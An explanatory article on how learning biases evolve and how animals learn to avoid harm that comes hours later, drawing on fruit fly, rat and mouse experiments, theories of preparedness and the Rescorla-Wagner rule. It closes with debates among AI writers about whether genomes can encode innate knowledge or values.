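After 40 generations, the researchers tested how well the flies learned to avoid an odour or a colour that had been paired with quinine. Where only odour had been reliable, flies had become more sensitive to quinine's pairing with odour and less sensitive to its pairing with colour. Selection also worked for colour, and Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports in her dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, that flies from worlds with reliable colours learned better about colours than about odours.

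This is direct evidence that a bias in learning can evolve, and quickly. The flies also became worse at learning about the unreliable cue, so they had not simply become better learners overall.

The experiment doesn't show what kind of bias evolved, because quinine was the only harm. Flies from the odour world may have evolved to connect odour with quinine especially readily, or just to notice odours more, whatever followed. An experimenter would need a second outcome, such as shock or sugar, to tell which. Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut during the pandemic, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, so this test would now probably require repeating the evolution experiment, which takes about two years.

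### Selecting for better learning

An older experiment changed how well flies learned, without setting one kind of cue against another. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept eight experimental and eight control populations of 150 adults per generation. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, his doctoral thesis, sets out the procedure:

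1. For three hours, in darkness, the flies could lay eggs on orange jelly or pineapple jelly. In the experimental populations, one of the two contained quinine.
2. For the next six hours they had fresh dishes of both jellies, without quinine.
3. The experimenters bred the next generation from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not contained quinine.
4. In the next generation, the quinine went into the other fruit.

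Because the bitter fruit alternated, an inborn preference for orange would have been right in one generation and wrong in the next. A fly had to learn which fruit to avoid and remember it for several hours. The control populations went through the same routine without quinine, so they had no bitter fruit to learn to avoid.

From about the fifteenth generation, the experimental flies clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter. Over 51 generations they evolved faster learning and better memory, and the improvement carried over to jellies they had never encountered. They had not become better at telling the fruits apart or more sensitive to quinine. During the experiment, an accidental insecticide poisoning wiped out one experimental and one control population and shrank others, and the researchers suspended selection for several generations.

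The actual penalty, the loss of offspring, came after the flies had chosen where to lay their eggs, and they could not observe it. Most insects in the wild also leave their eggs and never see the young. The flies learned instead from the taste of quinine, which they disliked from the start. Even in the first generation, they laid only about 2% of their eggs on jelly that contained it. Learning alone cannot deal with a penalty that the learner never perceives, so the flies needed an innate dislike of something that came earlier and predicted the loss.

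### The price of learning

Better learning has drawbacks for flies, which may explain why natural selection has not given it to all of them. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from populations with better learning competed less well than larvae from control populations. A fly from the better-learning populations has this disadvantage even if it never learns anything. Mery's thesis also reports a drawback to using the ability, as flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies that lived in similar conditions with nothing to learn.

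Learning ability also trades off against lifespan. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, but the difference disappeared with age. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests such trade-offs may be one reason flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could.

Evolving better learning may involve smaller trade-offs in other insects than in fruit flies. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that, in a species of parasitic wasp, breeding from the females that learned colours best improved learning within ten generations. *What are the costs of learning?* found only modest trade-offs in wasps bred this way.

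### Fixed aversions, prepared associations and open learning

The example of the 100 eggs also shows when a fly should not learn at all. Suppose one particular dish is safe in a fraction $f$ of generations. A fly born with a fixed preference for that dish saves $100f$ eggs on average. A fly that learns from a 95% reliable cue saves 95, or 92 if having the ability to learn means it lays three fewer eggs. Learning is then better only if $f$ is below 0.92. In Mery and Kawecki's experiment $f$ was 0.5, so a fixed preference could not succeed. Dunlap-Lehtilä tested the same trade-off over 30 generations of flies, varying both how reliable their experience was and how constant the best choice was. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two.

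Reliability alone can't predict what evolves when the first mistake may be fatal. Suppose that sampling the dishes kills one fly in ten before it lays, and that flies with a fixed preference avoid this risk by not sampling. The average for learners falls from 92 eggs to about 83, so flies with a fixed preference do better whenever $f$ is above 0.83. If sampling kills half of the learners, they average 46 eggs, which is worse than choosing a dish at random. Neither fly experiment included this danger, since quinine is unpleasant but did the flies no apparent harm.

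Fixed responses should therefore be most common where the same thing is harmful generation after generation, or where trying it is too dangerous. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) reports that fruit flies, without any experience, prefer to lay their eggs on fruit that contains limonene, a chemical in citrus, which helps protect their young from parasitic wasps. A fly could hardly learn this by trial and error, since it would have to see what happened to its eggs.

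A fixed response persists even when it is wrong. Lunau, An and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of learning in the proboscis reflex*, tried to retrain hoverflies, which extend their mouthparts towards yellow, the colour of much pollen. They rewarded flies with sugar on blue spots, and in some trials put bitter quinine on yellow ones. They also raised newly hatched flies on only blue food for four days. The flies still did not learn to extend their mouthparts to blue. This is a feeding response, but an equally rigid aversion would keep an animal away from a food long after it had become safe.

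A prepared association is a better solution when the harmful thing changes but the kind of cue that signals it does not. Poisonous plants differ from place to place, so a rat can't be born knowing which ones to avoid, but wherever it lives, the poison is in something it has eaten and probably tasted. Open learning, with no strong preference among kinds of cue, should do best when the useful kind of cue also changes between generations but stays the same long enough within a lifetime to be worth learning. The learner then needs more experience to find out which cue to trust, so it suffers more harm while learning.

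A species can evolve both an inborn preference and a better ability to learn what to prefer. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004), the same fruit was the right choice for the flies in every generation, so an inborn preference should have been enough, but learning ability still improved. According to Mery's thesis, learning sometimes slowed the evolution of the inborn preference and sometimes sped it up. If flies with a poor inborn preference can correct it by learning, they lose few eggs and selection against them is weak. If learning instead widens the gap between flies with good and poor preferences, selection is stronger and the inborn preference evolves faster.

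## How do animals learn from harm that comes hours later?

Most penalties lose much of their effect if they come even a few seconds late. In *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) gave twenty hungry rats a choice of two levers. One delivered a single food pellet, and the other delivered three pellets and a mild foot shock. At the start of each session the shock came immediately. It then came after a delay that grew in steps to sixteen seconds, and at the end of the session there was no shock.

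| Delay before the shock | Males' choices of the shock lever | Females' choices of the shock lever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| 4 seconds | 29% | 24% |
| 8 seconds | 43% | 33% |
| 12 seconds | 61% | 36% |
| 16 seconds | 79% | 42% |
| No shock | 83% | 45% |

A shock delayed by sixteen seconds deterred the rats hardly more than no shock at all. The comparison may understate the delayed shock's effect, because the trials without shock always came last and some rats were still avoiding the lever out of habit. Three females never chose it, even in the trials without shock.

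The rats apparently expected the shock, because they moved around less while waiting for it than they did after pressing the safe lever. They seem to have pressed the shock lever anyway because they discounted the delayed shock. When the experimenters added a light that stayed on from the press until the shock, the rats chose that lever less often. The delay was the same, but the light gave the rats an immediate warning, which may have become unpleasant in itself. Extra practice may also account for some of the change, since the same rats had already spent weeks on the version without the light.

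Rats will also accept more shock if it comes late. In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues (2024) let rats choose how much shock to accept for sugar pellets. Each press brought a pellet and a shock, and the shocks grew longer as the rat kept pressing. On average, rats accepted a total charge of about 1 millicoulomb per session when the shocks were immediate and about 8 when they were delayed by twelve seconds. Individual rats varied widely. The half that tolerated immediate shock better accepted more when it was delayed by just three seconds, while the other half accepted more only when the delay reached twelve.

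Delay also makes it harder to learn a new response. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, normal rats learned to press a lever for food more slowly when the food was delayed, for example by twenty seconds. Perin, in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, noted that early studies differed strikingly on how much delay matters. In one by John B. Watson, animals learned to dig through sawdust for food just as easily when the food was delayed.

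Data on delayed shocks make it look impossible for an animal to learn from an illness that comes hours later. Solinas and colleagues cite earlier work in which rats' aversion to a shock fell to about a quarter of its initial value at a delay of around eight seconds. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is the same for every second, then $\gamma^8 = 0.25$ and $\gamma$ is about 0.84. A penalty an hour away would then have a weight of $0.84^{3600}$, which is effectively zero. Animals' choices usually fit a hyperbola better, with a weight of $1/(1+kD)$ after a delay of $D$ seconds, which falls more slowly at long delays. Fitted to the same figure, though, the hyperbola still gives a penalty an hour away less than a thousandth of its full weight.

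### Illness after several hours

In 1966 Garcia, Frank Ervin and Koelling reported that rats learned to avoid a taste even when it was followed by illness only much later. They presented this as a challenge to the accepted view that animals learn only from immediate reinforcement. Two leading journals rejected the paper, according to *From fringe to mainstream*, Gradowski's history of the discovery. A researcher who had worked on delayed reinforcement for years dismissed Garcia's findings as extremely unlikely.

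Other researchers soon found similar results. *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats* (Kalat and Rozin, 1973) cites experiments from 1967 and 1968 in which rats learned to avoid a taste after a single illness that began several hours later. Taste aversion also weakens with delay, but over hours instead of seconds. In Kalat and Rozin's earlier work, rats avoided a new protein drink more strongly when the poison came half an hour after the drink than when it came four hours after. A delay of six hours left no significant aversion to sugar water.

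On Garcia's account, taste aversion gets around discounting by making a flavour that came before illness disgusting. The next time the rat tastes it, the penalty is immediate, so the rat doesn't have to weigh a small present pleasure against an illness hours away. Its brain still has to solve the credit assignment problem by linking the illness to a flavour it tasted hours before.

To learn from a poison, the rat also has to survive the first dose. The British ecologist Charles Elton studied poisoned baits for the war effort in the 1940s. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* reports that rats and mice often ate only a little of the bait, which made them very ill but didn't kill them. A full meal would have killed them before they could learn to avoid it.

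### Counting the competitors

The psychologist S. H. Revusky proposed in 1971 that animals link a harm to the most recent event that could count as its cause, and that delay impairs learning only because it gives other such events more opportunity to come in between. Almost any sight, sound or movement can count as the cause of a shock. For illness, only tastes and probably smells count, and a rat may experience very few of those in several hours.

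A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that events the animal could mistake for the cause occur at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second. If the true cause came $D$ seconds before the harm, the expected number of these events in between is $\lambda D$, and the chance that there are none is $e^{-\lambda D}$. The table uses invented rates, assuming that on average the rat notices a new sight, sound or movement every ten seconds but tastes something only every four hours.

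| Delay | Competitors if any event counts | Chance of none | Competitors if only tastes count | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 37% | 0.0007 | 99.9% |
| 1 minute | 6 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | 360 | About 0 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 4 hours | 1,440 | About 0 | 1 | 37% |

With these rates, a ten-second delay among sights and sounds hinders learning as much as a four-hour delay among tastes. The rule for learning is the same in both cases, and only the list of possible causes differs. This let Revusky defend general-process theory, which holds that all learning follows one process, and still explain why illness looks like an exception. But his explanation depends on the list, which is a bias, and the model doesn't explain where the list comes from.

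Rats learn less about a taste if experimenters give them other tastes before the illness, as Revusky's account predicts. The account also fits a result from the lever-pressing experiment with delayed food. The delay impaired learning less in rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. If rats failed at long delays only because they forgot what they had done, such damage should not have helped. The damaged rats may have learned less about their surroundings, so that fewer other cues competed with the lever to be associated with the food.

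When rats drink something new and then something familiar before falling ill, they mainly avoid the new drink, even though they had the familiar one closer to the illness. So the rule that rats blame the most recent taste can't be quite right. If familiar tastes don't count, even fewer tastes compete with the harmful food for blame. In the example, if one taste in ten is new, the chance that no competing taste comes between the food and an illness four hours later rises from 37% to 90%.

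Kalat and Rozin thought Revusky was probably partly right, but they had two objections. Learning weakened with longer delays even when rats had nothing to taste in between, whereas if competition were the only problem, those rats should have been able to learn over any delay. They also found that three new and distinctive drinks, which should have competed strongly, interfered rather little with learning about an earlier taste.

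### Learning that a food is safe

Kalat and Rozin proposed that a rat gradually learns that a food is safe as hours pass without illness, so an illness that comes late has to overcome what the rat has already learned. They offered this as an alternative to trace decay, the older idea that the memory of a taste fades until nothing is left to connect with the illness.

In one of their experiments, some rats drank a new solution once, then drank it again three weeks later and received poison half an hour after that. They developed a weaker aversion than rats that first drank the solution on the day of the poisoning. In similar tests, one earlier drink weakened the aversion about as much as three or seven did. Since rats can remember a drink for three weeks, they would hardly have forgotten it after six hours.

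Another experiment tested the two ideas against each other. Some rats drank a new solution half an hour before the poison, some drank it four hours before, and some drank it at both times. The rats that drank twice learned less than those that drank only half an hour before, and about as little as those that drank only four hours before. Kalat and Rozin found this in four versions of the experiment, two with a protein drink, one with sugar water, and one with salt water and shorter delays. If the trace of a taste fades, the later drink should have renewed it, and the rats that drank twice should have learned at least as much as those that drank only half an hour before. Competition from other tastes can't explain the result, since the rats that drank twice had no other taste just before the poison.

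This is reasonable, because a rat that is still well three and a half hours after its first drink has some evidence that the drink is harmless. It therefore has less reason to blame a second drink taken half an hour before the illness. Kalat and Rozin allowed that the rat might learn that the taste predicts nothing, rather than that it is safe. Either way, the delay gradient reflects learning during the delay, not forgetting.

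Both theories seem to need a bias. Revusky's requires a restriction on which events rats can associate with illness. Kalat and Rozin's requires rats to learn slowly that tastes are safe, which Kalat and Rozin regarded as an evolved adaptation to feeding. The theories are compatible, since one concerns which events rats can link to illness and the other concerns how long after an event they can still make the link. Rats anaesthetised during the delay learned over even longer intervals than usual, which fits both theories, because an unconscious rat neither tastes anything new nor learns that its last meal was safe.

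Such biases can replace much specific knowledge. Rats that lack a vitamin come to prefer food that contains it. *Specific Hungers and Poison Avoidance as Adaptive Specializations of Learning* (Rozin and Kalat, 1971) explains this preference by rats' ability to link tastes with bodily effects and to learn over long delays. With these abilities, a rat can learn which food makes it feel better, so it doesn't need a separate inborn craving for each vitamin.

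### How a flavour comes back during illness

Behavioural experiments can show that a rat remembers a flavour for hours, but not how its brain links that memory to a later illness. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) investigates this link in the brains of mice. The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them and familiar to others, who had drunk it on the previous four days. Half an hour later, an injection of lithium made them ill. Two days after that, they could choose between Kool-Aid and water. The mice for which the flavour had been new strongly avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

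The researchers then compared activity across the whole brain, using a protein that neurons produce after being active. The new flavour activated a network in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, more than the familiar flavour did. This difference appeared when the mice drank, when they fell ill and when they met the flavour again days later. The familiar flavour had its strongest effect in another region, the lateral septum. Artificially activating the lateral septum while mice drank a new flavour prevented them from learning the aversion.

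News of the illness reaches the amygdala from the hindbrain, through cells known as CGRP neurons after a molecule that they produce. Zimmerman and colleagues considered three ways in which this signal could meet a flavour from half an hour earlier:

- The neurons that responded to the flavour could keep firing throughout the delay.
- They could fall quiet and fire again when the illness signal arrives.
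- The illness signal could activate different neurons, which become part of the memory of the flavour later.

To find out which was right, the researchers tracked individual neurons in the central amygdala from the drink through the illness to the later test. The new flavour activated 34% of these neurons, and water activated 11%. Nearly all the activated neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, which is evidence against continuous firing. The researchers moved the mice to a different box for the delay so that the original surroundings could not remind them of the drink. Half an hour later, the researchers used light to switch on the CGRP neurons. The neurons that had responded to the new flavour fired again with each burst of light, while those that had responded to water hardly reacted. Illness from lithium also reactivated the flavour neurons.

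### Cause and correlation in the mouse experiments

There is good evidence that the CGRP neurons cause learning. Switching them on half an hour after mice drank a new flavour made the mice averse to it, even without lithium, but this did not work with a familiar flavour. When the researchers killed these neurons, lithium no longer selectively reactivated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned less. Blocking only the connection from the CGRP neurons to the central amygdala weakened learning but did not abolish it, so the signal must also take other routes.

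The evidence that reactivation itself causes learning is weaker. The flavour neurons that responded most to the CGRP signal also responded more strongly to the flavour at the later test, but that is a correlation. Killing the CGRP neurons can't show whether reactivation causes learning, because it also removes much of the illness signal, and a mouse without that signal would learn less even if reactivation played no part. A decisive experiment would prevent the flavour neurons from firing again while leaving the rest of the illness signal intact. Zimmerman and colleagues did not do this, and they write that reactivation "may support" learning from delayed feedback.

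The flavour neurons must also differ from their neighbours during the quiet half-hour, or the illness signal could not affect them selectively. The difference may involve an enzyme called protein kinase A (PKA). New flavours raised PKA activity in the central amygdala, while familiar flavours had little effect. The rise lasted tens of seconds, longer than the burst of firing but far shorter than the delay. The researchers presume that PKA's later effects on the neurons last much longer, but did not measure them.

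It is also unclear how precisely the illness signal selects among several new flavours, because the mice in the recordings had only one new flavour and plain water. If an animal eats two new foods and only one is poisonous, the illness might reactivate the neurons for both.

### What happens during the meal

Later in 2025, the preprint *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) reported that one group of these neurons responds to eating and a largely separate group responds to illness. In recordings from single CGRP neurons in mice, about 23% became active within seconds when hungry mice drank a liquid meal. Fat, sugar, salty water and a calorie-free sweetener had the same effect, but licking an empty bottle had almost none. In a further test, lithium, which makes mice ill, activated 43% of the neurons, and only 4% responded to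 both the meal and the lithium.

The researchers then tested whether the activity of CGRP neurons during the meal matters. Mice twice drank a new sweetener for half an hour and then received lithium. In some mice, the researchers used light to silence these neurons during drinking but not during the illness. These mice did not develop an aversion to the sweetener, even though the neurons could still respond to the lithium. Silencing did not change how much the mice drank the first time or, in a separate test, their liking for sweetness.

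For a mouse to learn from an illness, these cells apparently have to be active during the meal as well. Jarvie and colleagues suggest that this activity may tag the flavour neurons in the amygdala so that illness can reactivate them later, but they did not test this. The activity probably does not signal novelty, because the cells also responded to meals the mice had drunk many times.

The light silenced all of the CGRP neurons, so the experiment does not prove that the ones that respond to eating are responsible. That conclusion relies on the recordings, which show that those neurons were active during drinking. The mice received lithium at the end of the drinking session, so the experiment did not test a long delay. The investigators also knew which mice were in which group, so their expectations could have influenced the results.

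### Which of these biases are innate?

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that mice learn despite long delays by using "dedicated novelty-detection circuitry and built-in priors". But the mice in both their study and that of Jarvie and colleagues were more than eight weeks old, so neither experiment can show whether the circuits were there before the animals had any experience or were shaped by it.

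The evidence for innateness is strongest for rats' aversion to illness and their tendency to associate it with tastes more readily than with touch, because one-day-old rats already show both. Jarvie and colleagues traced inputs to the CGRP neurons from the tongue, oesophagus and gut, which may be part of the wiring behind this preference for tastes. But they studied adults, and none of these studies shows when the connections form.

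The tendency to blame new flavours for illness is harder to classify. Which flavours are new depends on what the animal has eaten before, but the tendency to blame them could be innate. It could also follow from a general rule of learning, because any learner that treats past safety as evidence will suspect a new food more than an old one. Kalat and Rozin point out that animals are also slower to connect a light or sound with shock if they have often met it before without consequences. So this bias helps animals learn from delayed illness, but it need not be an adaptation to poison.

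There is least evidence that the ability to learn over long delays is innate. Newborn rats lack this ability, which might develop with age regardless of what the animal eats or might depend on experience with food.

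## Are general learners alike?

Rats are slower to associate a familiar stimulus with either shock or illness, so they may learn about both by the same rules, even though the delays over which they can learn differ enormously. For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists of learning assumed the rules were the same.

In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats, dogs and chicks in boxes and timed their escapes. The times fell gradually, which suggested that the animals did not reason their way out. Thorndike concluded that a satisfying result strengthens whatever act came just before it, and that all species form such connections in the same way, though some form them faster or form more of them. He noticed an exception in cats that he let out for licking or scratching themselves. They learned to do it, but the lick soon shrank to a token movement.

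In 1981 the psychologist Gregory Kimble conceded that hundreds of studies had disproved a claim in his 1956 textbook, that an animal can learn just about any act it is capable of in response to any stimulus it can perceive. His claim was bolder than similar ones by Ivan Pavlov and B. F. Skinner. Pavlov, who trained dogs to salivate at signals for food, wrote that any natural phenomenon could serve as the signal. In 1956 Skinner printed response records from a pigeon, a rat and a monkey and remarked that it didn't matter which was which.

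Kimble stated equipotentiality, which does not hold for the rats that learned nothing about clicks after ten poisonings. Skinner's claim was different and is much harder to refute. He added that his three species differed in behaviour as much as in anatomy, and that they were similar only after he allowed for how each one senses and acts on its surroundings.

### From prepared to contraprepared

In a 1970 paper, Seligman challenged both claims. He put instinct and learning on a single scale of preparedness, defined by how much input an animal needs before it responds reliably, such as the number of times a cue must be paired with a harm. If the animal responds the first time it meets the cue, the response is an instinct and lies at the prepared extreme. The more pairings an association takes, the closer it lies to the contraprepared end.

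Seligman then used this continuum to question the evidence for general laws. Experimenters had chosen arbitrary events such as tones, lights and levers, hoping that laws found with them would hold for all events. But if arbitrary events come from the middle of the continuum, the laws may hold only there. Seligman therefore claimed that animals learn some associations more easily than others, and may also learn those associations in a different way.

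Seligman's case for the second part rested partly on taste aversion. Looking back in 1980, he listed five ways his dislike of sauce béarnaise differed from what he knew of Pavlovian conditioning. It formed over a six-hour delay, it attached only to the sauce, it had lasted thirteen years, it persisted even though he knew about the stomach flu, and it made evolutionary sense.

Experiments with rats support the claims about delay and selectivity. The aversion's thirteen-year duration is weaker evidence, because a learned response fades when the cue keeps coming without the harm, and a man who finds a sauce foul doesn't keep eating it. Rats that go on drinking a flavour without falling ill again lose their aversion. It is more interesting that the man's aversion persisted despite what he knew, because people in conditioning experiments often stop reacting to a signal once they learn that no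 more shocks are coming. But this is one man's report about one sauce. An evolutionary rationale might explain why a bias exists, but it can't show that an animal with the bias learns by a different law.

Seligman considered the paper a failure, despite more than 300 citations. He had hoped researchers would look for how associations differ with the species, its way of life and the stimuli. Instead, he wrote, they concentrated on similarities and paid "lip service" to evolution.

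### Is preparedness circular?

Seligman also recalled that even psychologists who welcomed his idea of preparedness found it somewhat ill-defined. Critics usually call it circular, because quick learning is often the only evidence for the preparedness that is supposed to explain it. Damianopoulos also called Bolles's idea of defence reactions circular.

To avoid circularity, researchers can predict what an animal will learn easily from something other than how easily it learns. Rozin and Kalat did this when they proposed that an animal will connect illness with whatever cues it uses to recognise food. Dunlap and Stephens went further by predicting which bias each of their fruit fly populations would evolve and then testing for it, so each population's history explained its preparedness.

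The idea of preparedness can also be made more specific by treating fast learning as one of several symptoms. If preparedness is a single dimension, associations that form in a few trials should also form over long delays, fade slowly and resist contrary knowledge. This prediction could easily be false, which is a point in its favour, but it hasn't held up well. One-day-old rats associated illness with taste and not with touch, yet could not learn the association across a half-hour delay. In people, most of the conditioning experiments did not find that responses to snakes and spiders faded more slowly than responses to other things.

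So an animal can have one of these properties without the others, and Seligman's single scale is probably several separate scales. In particular, evidence that an animal learns quickly about some harm doesn't show that it could still learn if the harm were delayed by hours.

### One rule with different settings

Defenders of general-process theory had a good reply to Seligman's suggestion that the laws themselves vary. Taste aversion looks strange in its timing and choice of cues, but it shows most of the standard effects of conditioning. It weakens as the delay between flavour and illness grows, and it fades when the flavour comes repeatedly without illness. Animals learn it more slowly for familiar flavours, and a strong cue can keep them from learning about a weaker one, as happened with Martin's quail and guinea pigs. It also shows blocking: if a rat already expects illness from one flavour,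 and then falls ill after drinking that flavour mixed with a new one, it learns little about the new one. Alexandra Logue reviewed the evidence in 1979 and found that taste aversion differed from other learning mostly in degree. Domjan, whose own experiments did much to establish selective association, also came to doubt that such exceptions required a separate theory of learning.

A rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 shows how far one process can stretch. Let $V_c$ be how strongly an animal expects a harm after cue $c$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the harm that arrives. After each trial the expectation changes by

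$$\Delta V_c = k\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

where $V_{\text{total}}$ adds up the expectations from all the cues present and $k$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The animal learns from surprise, meaning the difference between what it expected and what it got. Blocking follows directly. If the old flavour already predicts the illness in full, then $\lambda - V_{\text{total}}$ is zero, and the new flavour gains nothing.

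Seligman's continuum also follows from changing $k$ alone. If an animal starts with no expectation and meets a single cue, its expectation after $n$ trials is $\lambda\,[1-(1-k)^n]$. The rates below are invented.

| Learning rate $k$ | Trials to reach half of full strength | Seligman's term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Prepared |
| 0.05 | 14 | Unprepared |
| 0.01 | 69 | Contraprepared |
| 0 | Never | Contraprepared |

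An experimenter who saw only the number of trials could easily take these for different kinds of learning.

However, Rescorla and Wagner's original rule can't explain Garcia and Koelling's result. It makes the learning rate the product of one number for the cue and another for the harm, and the double dissociation ruled out that kind of explanation. The rule can fit the result only if each pair of cue and harm has its own rate. With ten kinds of cue and ten kinds of harm, that takes 100 numbers instead of 20. The extra numbers are the preparedness, and the rule doesn't explain where they come from.

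Even with those extra numbers, the rule doesn't fit every finding. In the experiments with almond-scented water, rats learned a stronger aversion to the scent when the water was also sweet. The rule predicts a weaker one, because the sweetness should have made the illness less surprising. Some psychologists took this as evidence that feeding follows special laws. Paula Durlach and Rescorla argued in 1980 that a second general process was involved. The rats connected the scent with the sweetness and the sweetness with the illness, so the scent reminded them of a taste they now disliked. Durlach and Rescorla supported this account by showing that removing the aversion to the taste also weakened the aversion to the smell.

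### Tuning a memory

Lotem and Halpern (2025) present the most developed recent version of the shared-process view in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*. They compare minds with vertebrate limbs, where evolution has made legs, wings and flippers by modifying one set of bones. In their theory, an animal builds a network that represents things in its environment and the links between them. Genes may supply a few links to start with, but they mostly influence the network indirectly, by setting how fast each memory strengthens and decays and what the animal pays attention to.

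In one of their examples, each encounter with something adds 1 unit to its weight in memory, the weight decays by 0.1 units a minute, and a weight of 4 makes the memory permanent. With these settings, an animal that meets the thing every five minutes will remember it permanently after about half an hour, but one that meets it once an hour never will, because each unit decays within ten minutes.

With those settings, an animal would never learn from a penalty that strikes once an hour, however many times it suffered. If a harmful event added 4 units, one experience would be enough, and the theory allows animals to evolve a rule that gives extra weight to signs of danger. But decay normally weeds out coincidences, which is why Lotem and Halpern compare it to a test of statistical significance. Without that filter, an animal that remembers a harm for good after one experience will sometimes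 blame the wrong cause, such as a sauce it ate before getting stomach flu.

They also count the rats' preference for taste as tuning and place it among the mechanisms that select what an animal takes in. A simple filter that let in tastes and kept out lights couldn't explain why rats learned about the same light when a shock followed it. The filter would have to depend on the harm, for example by giving recent tastes more weight once the animal feels sick.

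Explanations by tuning have the same weakness as preparedness, because a theorist who can choose the settings after seeing the results can fit nearly any animal's behavior. Lotem and Halpern think that a theory of this scope is unlikely to be quite right. The shared-process view can be tested only through predictions that hold under any settings, such as that an animal able to learn an association at all will also show blocking with it.

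### Could a genome hold the knowledge?

Writers on AI have had much the same dispute about brains, often with little reference to the psychologists. In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, argued that the brain is a "universal learning machine". On his view, the brain starts with innate machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and learns everything else. He contrasted this with the idea, popular in evolutionary psychology, that the mind is a collection of specialised modules whose workings are largely innate.

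Part of his evidence came from experiments, reported in 2000, in which neuroscientists rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, as visual cortex does, and the animals could use it to see, though less well than normal. If incoming signals can turn auditory cortex into visual cortex, the function of auditory cortex can't be fully innate. Critics replied that the rewired region's poorer performance shows that cortex isn't entirely general-purpose, and that many newborn mammals behave in complex ways before they have had time to learn.

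Cannell also appealed to the size of the genome. Genes can specify every connection in a worm with a few hundred neurons. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Storing even one bit per connection would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes must therefore build most of the brain by general recipes.

This argument counts strongly against large amounts of innate knowledge but only slightly against preparedness, because a readiness to connect the mouth with the gut could take up very little of the genome. Cannell's own account of taste includes such a bias. In it, babies are born with taste detectors and a simple scale of what tastes good or bad, and experience revises the scale until some adults enjoy coffee and beer.

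Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2022 what the genome could refer to, rather than how much it could hold. To hardwire a fear of death, for example, genes would have to build a circuit that responds whenever a person thinks about death. But people learn the concept of death, and the neurons that come to represent it differ from one brain to another, so genes can't specify in advance where to connect the circuit. Signals from the senses arrive by nerves whose position is predictable, so genes could build a circuit that reacts to a certain pattern in the eye, but hardly one that reacts to the thought of being cheated. Turner put the chance that the genome directly detects several such thoughts at about 3%.

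For harm, this would mean that genes can make pain, nausea and bitterness unpleasant but can't make an animal avoid poison as such. The evidence on animals fits this well. Rats innately dislike feeling ill and readily link illness to tastes, both of which depend on signals from the body, but they have to learn which foods are poisonous.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Turner had misunderstood how evolution works. Genetic differences produce slightly different animals, and those that work better leave more offspring, so genes never have to find a finished concept in a brain. Miller argued that, by Turner's reasoning, evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina either, since no gene contains a plan of the finished organ. He also pointed out that selection can rely on regularities in the environment. Lungs need oxygen to develop properly, but nobody would say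 they learn their structure from the air.

The comparison with a spine doesn't quite answer Turner, because a spine grows in the same place in every animal and a learned concept may not. But Miller is right that selection needs only a mechanism that works. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous moving object they see, which is usually their mother. For this, the genome needs to encode only a crude detector that directs learning toward the right object at the right age, not the concept "my mother". So Turner's argument limits how genes can produce a complex fear, but it doesn't show that they can't.

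Miller's remark about lungs also applies to Testa's suggestion that rats learn from ordinary meals that tastes go with illness. If every rat has such meals, the bias can evolve to depend on them, and it is then hard to say whether the bias is innate or learned. For avoiding harm, it may matter more whether the rat has the bias before it first encounters poison.

Miller's other evidence was that many human values are heritable, and become more so with age, but this is consistent with both sides' views. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic variation. The number of feet a person has has low heritability, since most people who lack a foot lost it through accident or disease, yet genes build feet. Turner and his co-author Quintin Pope replied that genes could influence values through the settings of the learning process. Byrnes added that people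 with similar innate rewards might end up living similar lives as they get older and have more choice.

### The rats that wanted salt

Byrnes thinks the innate part of the brain steers the part that learns from scratch by sending it rewards and other signals. He guesses that a programmer could describe the innate rewards in thousands of lines of code, but that an adult's learned desires would take millions or billions of lines.

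He illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. Each time a lever appeared, a device then squirted extremely salty water into the mouths of rats that had never lacked salt. The rats found this disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that made their bodies react as if they were badly short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and gnawed it, although no salty water came.

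A learner that stores a single value for the lever couldn't do this. All its experience with the lever was bad, so it would stay away until it had tasted the salt while salt-deprived and found it good. The rats didn't need to taste it first, so they must have learned what the lever predicted, and something else, presumably innate, made that prediction attractive when their bodies needed salt. Byrnes has since changed his account of how the brain does this, but the distinction between the learned prediction and what makes it attractive doesn't depend on those details.

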